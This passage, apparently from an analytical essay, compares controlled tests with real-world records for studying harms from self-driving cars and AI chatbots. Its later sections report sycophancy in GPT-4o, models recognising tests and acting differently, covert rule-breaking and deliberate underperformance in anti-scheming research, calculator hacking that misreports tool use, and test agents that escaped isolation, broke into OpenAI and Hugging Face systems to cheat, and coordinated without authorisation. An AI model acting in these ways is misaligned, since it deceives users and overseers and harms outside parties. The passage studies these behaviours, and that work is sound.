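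Before the crash, the Model S had done extremely well in the insurance industry's tests of automatic emergency braking, as Mays reported for Cars.com. The car in the crash had different software from the one tested, but Tesla told investigators that the differences weren't significant. The tests measured whether a car would stop behind a stationary vehicle, not whether it would stop for a trailer crossing its path. Towing a trailer across a test track is not difficult, so a controlled test of that scenario could have revealed the weakness.

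The design fault was even easier to find, because anyone with a Model S could have switched on Autopilot on a road with cross traffic and seen that the car allowed it. It is harder to find out whether drivers would then stop paying attention, and the month-long trials of assisted driving are better suited to that question than a short test.

### A test car that killed a pedestrian

A car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes it as an automated test vehicle, a modified Volvo with a system still in development. No member of the public could buy it or ride in it. Uber was testing before release, as critics of early deployment recommend, but it did so on a public street, where the test put other people at risk. The case therefore doesn't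 clearly support either side of the argument about where to study harm.

The police learned a lot from outside the car. They concluded that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television programme and that the crash was "entirely avoidable". They also closed a street to test the lighting, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Board Wants to Learn Cause of Fatal Uber Autonomous Car* (2019). A staged test can therefore help explain a crash.

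Using data from inside the car, the NTSB found that Vasquez had been looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber hadn't designed its software to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* reports that, after earlier misclassifications, the software identified Herzberg as a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop safely. According to Insurance Journal (2019), Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking and hadn't designed its software to brake hard to make an unavoidable crash less severe. At 40 mph, a car travels about 70 feet in 1.2 seconds, roughly the distance it needs to stop with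 its brakes fully on. Braking hard at that moment would probably not have prevented the collision, but it would have greatly reduced the car's speed at impact.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed several contributing factors:

- Uber assessed safety risks poorly, supervised its safety drivers poorly and had no adequate way to counter their complacency, all of which the board traced to a weak safety culture.
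- Herzberg was impaired by drugs and crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transportation department did too little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles, as AZPM reported.

Visual Expert, a website on human perception in accidents, criticises this ranking. The NTSB accepted that people get worse at monitoring an automated car even within a short session. If so, Uber had given Vasquez a task people predictably fail at, and it seems odd to treat her failure as the cause and Uber's decisions as background. This is a good objection, but it concerns emphasis, since the board had described Uber's failings in detail and addressed them in its recommendations. The board asked federal regulators to review companies' plans before letting test vehicles onto public roads, according to METRO Magazine's *'Inadequate safety culture' to blame for Uber's automated vehicle crash* (2019).

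Of the five cases here, this is the clearest example of a failure that a controlled test would have found. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk is one of the 14 situations in Liu and colleagues' driving exam, and Uber could have tested for it by pushing a dummy and a bicycle across a dark track. An inspector with access to the design documents might not have needed a test, because the documents would have shown that the software made no allowance for such pedestrians. Uber's managers needed only to check on the safety drivers to discover that they were distracted, but Raji and Dobbe noted that the managers rarely did so.

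### What Cruise told its regulators

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which also hit her. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, causing serious injuries.

A witness could have described the dragging, but only the company could explain why the car had moved. According to Cruise, the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side impact. The car responded by moving out of the traffic, which would be sensible after a scrape along the side, and dragged a person along the road as it did so.

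Cruise then gave an incomplete account of the crash. It hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out how this had happened. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed more than 200,000 internal documents (Rogerson, 2024, *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*). Few outside researchers get that much access to a company.

Cruise intended to show regulators the whole video in their meetings, but connection problems sometimes prevented this. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise's staff never mentioned the dragging aloud because they preferred to let the "video speak for itself". The company showed journalists an incomplete video because it was preoccupied with blaming the human driver. It also kept giving out incomplete facts after it had learned more, according to ITS International's *Cruise says it 'fell woefully short' in aftermath of October 2023 collision*.

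Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, uncoordinated procedures, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, according to Luu, who published detailed notes on the firm's report. Cruise stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned.

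The law firm's clients were both Cruise and its owner, General Motors, but the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length and does not cover those at General Motors. A company that pays for an inquiry can show investigators more than a regulator usually sees, but it can also limit what they examine. Whether regulators would see the report was not entirely Cruise's decision. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, the company acknowledged that a judge there had directed it to submit a copy (Cruise, 2024).

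A tester would have been unlikely to think of a pedestrian thrown under the car by another vehicle. But the danger came from a more general decision, to drive on after a collision without making sure nobody was underneath. Engineers could have tested for that by putting a dummy under a stationary car, or by feeding the software the wrong type of impact in a simulator. Many tests would miss it because they measure whether the car avoids a collision, and they end once it hits something. No test of the car would have revealed how Cruise's staff would treat the regulators.

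### The missing Tesla data

Cruise had the video and failed to explain it properly. In the Benavides case, Tesla told the plaintiffs that it couldn't find the crucial data.

In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he dropped his phone and bent down to pick it up. Electrek reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

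From the outside, the crash looked like ordinary distracted driving. McGee told the emergency operator he had dropped his phone and hadn't been looking. Lawyers for Angulo and for Benavides Leon's family wanted to know what the car had detected, but Tesla said it could not find the data. The lawyers had a copy of the Autopilot computer's contents and took it to a hacker known as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. He found the key data within minutes, marked for deletion, according to a Washington Post account quoted by FlowingData (2025).

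According to a court order in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe while McGee was reaching for his phone, but it gave no warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Without such data, a jury could reasonably have assumed that the car had failed to detect the obstacles. PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* reports that the hacker also made an annotated video from the data, which he says shows Autopilot planning a path straight through the Tahoe.

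The plaintiffs' expert witness told the jury that Tesla had deleted the missing data after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). A Tesla software manager testified that somebody had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he couldn't explain how or why, according to a summary by the law firm Singleton. Electrek reports that the judge penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations connected with the data.

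On 1 August 2025 the jury awarded $243 million against Tesla, including $200 million in punitive damages. It put most of the blame on McGee but held Tesla partly responsible. Tesla asked the judge to overturn the verdict, arguing that the evidence about the missing data was irrelevant and had misled the jury, according to Fortune (2025). Interviewed for Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Koopman and another expert explained the size of the award by pointing to factors other than the missing data, such as Tesla's failure to stop drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads.

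The judge upheld the verdict on 20 February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. Business groups supported Tesla in a brief filed on 9 July, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The court may still change the award or order a new trial, but neither would change what the car detected.

This investigation was possible without Tesla's cooperation because McGee owned the car and its computer survived. Nobody could recover a robotaxi's data this way unless a court or regulator obtained the hardware from the operator. Reaching a verdict also took a lawsuit and more than six years.

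A controlled test could have shown beforehand that a Model S on Autopilot would drive through a stop sign. The NTSB had already warned in 2017, after Brown's death, that Tesla let people use the system on roads it wasn't designed for. Investigators learned little new about that hazard from McGee's crash, but the recovered data showed that the car had detected the danger but hadn't responded to it.

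### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's trouble with school buses has caused no deaths or injuries, but it is one of the most useful cases because outsiders, the company and two federal bodies each found something the others hadn't.

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding sign on its side. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a driverless Waymo going around a stopped school bus (Michigan Public, 2025). NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) lists one media report and no complaints. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA concluded that there had very probably been other such incidents.

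The best evidence that Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses came from schools in Austin, Texas. The district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024 to catch drivers who passed them illegally, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. On 20 November 2025, the district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars had passed stopped buses 19 times since the school year began (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*). In one video, a car drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused.

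The videos showed what the cars did but not why. Waymo gave an explanation in December in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers complete when they recall a product. Waymo's software is designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August, the company released a version with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. A car with this version might stop correctly for a school bus, then wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way.

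Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued past its stop arm. In October its engineers noticed that such events had become more common and traced them to the new software release, which nobody could have done from the bus cameras. Waymo sent corrected software to its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 24 November NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on one eight days later. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software.

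Waymo could have found this fault before release by running the new version in simulation against a stopped school bus with other traffic nearby. It had thousands of simulated scenarios for such tests, and the recall report doesn't explain why its testing missed the problem. An outsider could have staged the same scene only if Waymo had lent them a driverless car.

The fault may also not explain every pass. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November, whereas the Austin district alone had counted 19 passes by 20 November. The figures aren't directly comparable, since a pass may not lead to a citation.

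### Passes after the software fix

The district complained that five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo said, in a letter of 5 November, that new software was in place. These five are weak evidence that the new software didn't fix the problem, because Waymo didn't finish installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may still have been running the old version. Passes after that date are harder to explain this way. On 1 December a Waymo passed a bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

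Early that month the district offered its buses and a car park for tests. Its transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that Waymo brought two cars and the district provided seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. He said there were "another two or three violations" afterwards. A Waymo statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* seems to refer to the same session, describing a joint effort to collect data on different light patterns and conditions.

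Such a test could reveal whether the cars misread certain lights. It was less suited to the fault in the recall, in which a car stopped for the bus and then left because of a mistaken prediction about traffic. Two Waymos and a row of buses in a car park may never trigger that prediction. Four hours is also a short time to reproduce something that happened about 1.5 times a week across the whole city.

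The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026 and found a cause that neither the recall nor the car park test had dealt with. Its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin at about 7:55 am on 12 January. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended.

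On video, this incident looks just like the fault in the recall, with a Waymo stopping for a bus and then passing it too soon. The human assistant's wrong answer appears only in the record of the exchange, and new prediction software would not have prevented it. The preliminary report doesn't explain why the assistant gave that answer, and the board hasn't yet determined a probable cause.

Waymo could study this kind of error without putting a car on the road, by showing its assistants recorded scenes of school buses on the screens they normally use and counting the wrong answers. An outside psychologist could run the same experiment, but would need Waymo's footage and a copy of the interface to get a realistic result.

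Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning, four of them before the Waymo moved. William Riggs, a professor who studies automated vehicles, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that the cars weren't entirely to blame in all of the Austin cases and that people were treating different situations as the same. The 12 January incident supports his second point. He also expected software updates to keep the fleet from making the same error twice. That is harder to defend, because another Waymo passed a bus in Austin on 25 March while children were boarding. The NTSB is investigating that incident too, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026).

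On 6 November 2026 NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a "recall query" (RQ26006) to assess whether the correction had been adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA said "a majority" of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing the new software. NHTSA didn't publish the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

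This shows that the correction didn't end the problem, but not that the cars failed to improve. The faulty version had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before the correction. If schools were open for about 35 of the 50 weeks that followed, a constant weekly number of incidents would put roughly four-fifths of them after the correction. "A majority" could therefore be consistent with a substantial improvement, and a growing fleet would also meet more buses.

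The statement suggests that the public had heard about only some of the incidents. If NHTSA counted most of the 19 early passes in Austin, it must have identified at least a similar number after the correction. But the district had reported only five more by mid-January, so the others must have happened later, in other cities, or out of view of the district's cameras.

*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. A citation also requires someone to notice a vehicle passing a school bus illegally and act on it, and many buses have no cameras.

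### Causes and rates

Investigators could explain what happened on 12 January without a comparison group because they could follow each step, from the question the car sent to the assistant's answer to the car's departure. Other causal claims are less secure. The NTSB attributed Brown's inattention to his reliance on Autopilot, but people without Autopilot also stop watching the road, and many who rely on it never crash. One case can make it plausible that reliance is dangerous, but researchers have to compare many drivers to find out how much it raises the risk.

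These investigations can also uncover organisational causes. Investigators read internal documents and questioned employees, and learned that Uber's managers neglected to supervise their drivers and that Cruise was too preoccupied with defending itself to tell regulators what had happened. Track tests and tables of crashes would not have revealed either problem. Investigators can't tell from these two cases how common such behaviour is in the industry, because they were called in only after something had gone wrong.

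A single event is almost useless for estimating a rate. If a fleet has had one failure, the exact 95% interval for the expected number of failures runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower. Even this interval assumes that the researcher picked the fleet before knowing about the failure. But these five cases became known because someone died, was badly hurt or had a camera running.

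Counting more events doesn't solve the problem without a measure of exposure. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* reports that the Austin district had issued more than 6,700 citations for passing buses since August 2025, or about 350 for each of Waymo's 19 passes. Waymo's cars passed buses illegally at a lower rate than other drivers only if they accounted for more than about one in 350 encounters with stopped buses.

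In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (3 December 2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of every incident, the software version involved, the car's planned path and any remote assistance. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer. A researcher without the power to compel answers could count the passes on the district's videos, but would need Waymo to disclose how often its cars had stopped and waited.

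## Experiments and observation compared for chatbots and AI agents

With cars, controlled tests were better at finding causes, and road records were better at showing how often harm occurred. Chatbots have a shorter history, and their harms are harder to count because harmful conversations don't lead to police reports as crashes do. But in 2025 OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published both an observational study and a randomised trial of ChatGPT's emotional effects, so the two methods can be compared directly.

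### The emotional effects of ChatGPT

The observational study in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the chatbot calling someone "honey", so that no person had to read them. The researchers focused on people who talk to ChatGPT aloud, because they expected speech to encourage emotional use. They compared a random sample of these people with "power users", who were among the 1,000 heaviest users of the voice mode on at least one day.

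The researchers closely examined the conversations of roughly 6,000 power users, most of whom showed each cue rarely or never. The cues were common in the top tenth, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. Over three months, emotional cues increased in a few power users and decreased in others, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else in the users' lives was responsible.

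Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report the trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and randomly assigned each of them to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally engaging voice. They also assigned each participant personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups of about 109 people each.

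| | Observational study | Randomised trial |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Over 3 million conversations and 4,076 survey replies | 981 people and 31,857 conversations |
| Length | Three months | 28 days |
| Who chose text or voice | The user | The researchers |
| What the researchers measured | Emotional cues, and users' opinions of ChatGPT | Loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use, as well as emotional cues |

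The trial and the observational data differed most clearly on voice. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional cues were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. In the trial, Phang and colleagues found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional cues, and the text chatbot's own messages contained more of them than those of either voice version. They concluded that people who want an emotional conversation tend to choose voice. Driving data are confounded in the same way when drivers switch on assistance mainly on easy roads.

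That explanation is plausible, but the trial doesn't prove it. Almost 70% of the participants had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and they joined partly for the $100 payment. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that assigning voices and topics probably reduced the amount of emotional use. The trial is good evidence that voice doesn't make the average volunteer much more emotional, but weaker evidence about lonely people who would have chosen voice themselves.

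The trial could also measure what the conversation logs don't contain, such as whether people became lonelier. After adjusting for the time people spent with the chatbot, Fang and colleagues found that those assigned to either voice were slightly less lonely and slightly less emotionally dependent than those assigned to text. The differences in loneliness were about 0.04 points or less on a scale from 1 to 4.

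The adjustment for time also weakens the comparison. Participants spent 4.35 minutes a day with the text chatbot and 6.16 with the engaging voice, so their usage depended partly on which one they were assigned. Comparing people with equal usage, such as six minutes a day, therefore means comparing unusually keen users of the text chatbot with roughly average users of the engaging voice, a difference that random assignment was supposed to prevent.

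The trial's most worrying result has a similar weakness. People who used the chatbot more ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and depended on it more. But the researchers didn't randomly assign the amount of use beyond the five-minute minimum, so on this question the trial was an observational study, though one with good questionnaires. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but someone who lost a job in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues couldn't rule out that holidays or the season explained a small fall in average loneliness.

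Of the 2,539 people recruited, only 981 finished. The groups ended up similar in size, which is reassuring, but the chatbot may have led different kinds of people to quit in each group.

A trial of this size is also nearly useless for studying rare harms. If ChatGPT seriously harmed one user in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that it seriously harmed none of the 981 participants. ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users at the time, so the same rate would mean about 400,000 people seriously harmed. Someone with the company's logs could look for those people among the heaviest users, but would still need a comparison to find out how they would have fared without the chatbot.

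### Medical advice

The ChatGPT trial needed OpenAI's help to set up special accounts. A trial of medical advice published the same year shows that researchers can learn a lot about harm without usage data.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems, taken from ten scenarios written by doctors. The participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, with options from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and the rest to a control group that could use any source, such as a search engine.

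When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models on average identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who consulted the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

The conversations help explain the gap. Some people left out important details, and some didn't adopt a correct suggestion from the model. Bean and colleagues also tried replacing the human participants with language models playing patients, which would have been much cheaper. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results predicted poorly where real people would fail. Tests of self-driving cars have the same problem when simulated drivers accelerate where a human would brake.

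With a medical chatbot, as with driver assistance, the result depends on both the machine and the person using it. Testing the model alone would have suggested that it was nearly ready to advise patients, much as the Tesla Model S did very well in braking tests that didn't involve an inattentive driver. Testing the model and people together revealed the failure in this case, and it required only volunteers and models that anyone could use. This is strong evidence against the claim that such failures become visible only after release.

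The trial can't show how many people chatbots have misled about their health. The participants weren't ill, and a person with real chest pain might describe it more carefully or ask more questions. All three models are now old. A newer one may be better at getting missing details from users, and the only way to find out is to repeat the trial with it.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when this was bad for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. Based on what it had seen by Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

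OpenAI had checked the update before releasing it. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. The safety tests were mostly about people trying to misuse the model, which wasn't the problem here. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users with the new version seemed to like it, and OpenAI released the update on the strength of their approval, despite the testers' unease.

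OpenAI could have looked for this harm before release, even though it may seem like one that only deployment could reveal. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its guidelines for the model discouraged it. But its checks before release included no test for sycophancy, and it began adding one afterwards. Waymo likewise missed a failure it could have looked for in the case of the school buses.

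The A/B test was a controlled experiment on real users of a deployed product, so it combined the advantages of experiment and observation, yet its results still favoured the sycophantic version. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the new version, and people often like flattery. Relying on users' approval may also have helped to cause the sycophancy. OpenAI had begun training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

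Evidence from another company suggests that the problem is general. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used automated tools to analyse 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, the consumer service of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, for signs that a conversation might distort a user's view of reality, judgement of values or actions. It found severe signs in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, though the rate was higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion, so a company that judged its chatbot by those ratings would be rewarding potentially harmful conversations.

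Only a company, or someone it trusts with its logs, can do a study of that size, and a trial with 1,000 participants could easily have missed the pattern. But the researchers counted hazards, and the logs don't show whether a user who got bad advice about a marriage went on to leave it. The researchers also chose factors they could identify from a single conversation, so they could have missed a dependence that builds up over months of individually harmless conversations. Their first automated filter discarded slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs.

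OpenAI concluded from the GPT-4o release that its tests wouldn't catch everything and that real use helps it spot subtle changes in tone or style. The company did notice the problem within days, partly from users' complaints, just as Tesla owners noticed phantom braking without access to the car's software. But OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people had acted on the model's encouragement in the meantime.

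### Models that recognise a test

Better tests could have caught the GPT-4o fault because the model had no obvious reason to flatter testers less than users. Other faults may be harder to test for, since a language model may recognise a test and behave differently during it. Evaluation awareness, as researchers call this recognition, threatens the external validity of laboratory tests. The problem has little parallel in cars, because a Tesla is not expected to brake better for a child-sized dummy than for a real child.

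Many safety tests are easy to recognise because they are contrived. To find out whether a model would deceive its operators, for example, a tester may invent a company, give the model a goal that conflicts with the company's rules and leave it an obvious way to cheat. A model may behave well in this scenario because it is safe, or because the scenario looks like a test. It can also behave worse than it would in real use if it treats the scenario as a game without consequences.

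In September 2025 Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting, then measured how often it took "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Across 26 evaluations, the rate fell from 13% to 0.4%.

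The researchers couldn't rule out that part of this apparent success came from the model recognising the tests. Its written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, and their checks showed that awareness of being tested reduced covert actions and unawareness increased them. How much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use is unknown.

Newer models seem to be better at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use. It showed each record to a model and asked up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a practical purpose. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The model's result was the chance that a randomly chosen test would score higher than a randomly chosen real conversation, which would be 0.5 for a model that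 was guessing and 1 for a perfect one.

The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model scored highest in each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Anthropic's scores rose the most, from 0.76 for a small earlier model to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6.

These scores depend a good deal on how researchers measure them. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores for real conversations, when ideally it would account for none. Conversations written by Claude tended to score as more like real use in all the models they examined. A researcher who took the real conversations mostly from Claude and the tests from elsewhere could mistake a difference in writing style for evaluation awareness. The real conversations also came from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

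Asking a model directly whether it was being tested shows what it can recognise, which may be more than it would notice unprompted. Counting how often it mentions being tested without being asked can also mislead. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute tried both methods on two versions of Claude Opus. When asked afterwards, version 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and version 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time, but unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who relied only on unprompted mentions would have concluded that evaluation awareness had fallen sharply, even though the ability to recognise tests had more than tripled.

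*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the model's developers compare how often it mentions being tested, unprompted, in safety tests and in real traffic. A much higher rate in the tests suggests that they are unrealistic. According to the report, however, a low rate doesn't show that the tests are realistic, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some mentions are welcome, as when a model points out that a user is trying to trick it into breaking its rules.

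One response, in line with the argument for model organisms, is to create the fault deliberately. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to infer from a prompt that it is being tested while leaving this out of its written reasoning. Other researchers can use this model to check whether their methods detect awareness that a model doesn't mention. This helps improve those methods, but it can't show how much of a commercial model's good behaviour in tests depends on recognising that it is being tested.

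### Tests built from real conversations

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, testers could use real conversations instead. OpenAI researchers tried this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had a new model write the next reply before its release. Another model then graded the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

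This resembles Waymo's replays of fatal crashes, except that Williams and colleagues took ordinary conversations at random, so they could estimate a rate.

The replayed conversations largely solved the problem of models recognising tests. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conventional tests as tests, depending on the type. It labelled only 5.38% of real conversations as tests, many of them with users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. The rate for replayed conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

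When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between one model and the next, the method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly, was right 54% of the time in the same categories, little better than chance. The forecasts are less impressive than this suggests, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change a lot. The researchers also compared the method with assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, the method beat this assumption in 11 cases and wasn't more accurate overall.

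It also made one very large error. GPT-5.1 had developed a habit called calculator hacking, using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times in every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced the error mainly to differences between the simulated conditions and those in ChatGPT. However, they found that an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed the habit before GPT-5.1's release. This is encouraging evidence that the method can find failures nobody had thought of, though it is only one case and the researchers already knew about the habit.

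Williams and colleagues replayed one reply at a time, so their method can't show how a user would have responded to the new model or whether the user would have become dependent on it after a month. It can also miss rare failures. If a model does something disastrous once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, as Feng and colleagues did with dangerous traffic.

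Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly without OpenAI's conversations, so Williams and colleagues reran it with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection that volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The WildChat forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. When two models were compared, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time about which would misbehave more often. In a related check, OpenAI noted that volunteers may leave out sensitive conversations and that people have changed how they use chatbots since the data were collected. Public data seem good enough for a rough comparison of models but too weak for judging whether a particular harm has become more common.

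Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because they also take actions. An agent may edit files, run programs and send requests over the internet, and each action changes what it encounters next. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees working with the company's coding agent, and had another language model imitate the responses of the agent's tools. When the imitator had enough information, including a copy of the original code, a model shown a real record and a simulated one did no better than chance at picking the real one. They didn't let the new agent act on live systems because it might have caused the harm they were trying to predict, by leaking private information or doing other damage.

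### Tests that did harm

That danger became real in July 2026, when OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could break into computer systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

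The models were mostly trying to cheat. They had been set 898 very difficult tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some models looked for answers elsewhere, which led them into other organisations' systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used a shared message board that nobody had authorised.

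The people running the tests were slow to realise that models were escaping their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs of this. One team had noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related problem in early July didn't grasp its significance. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own tests four days later.

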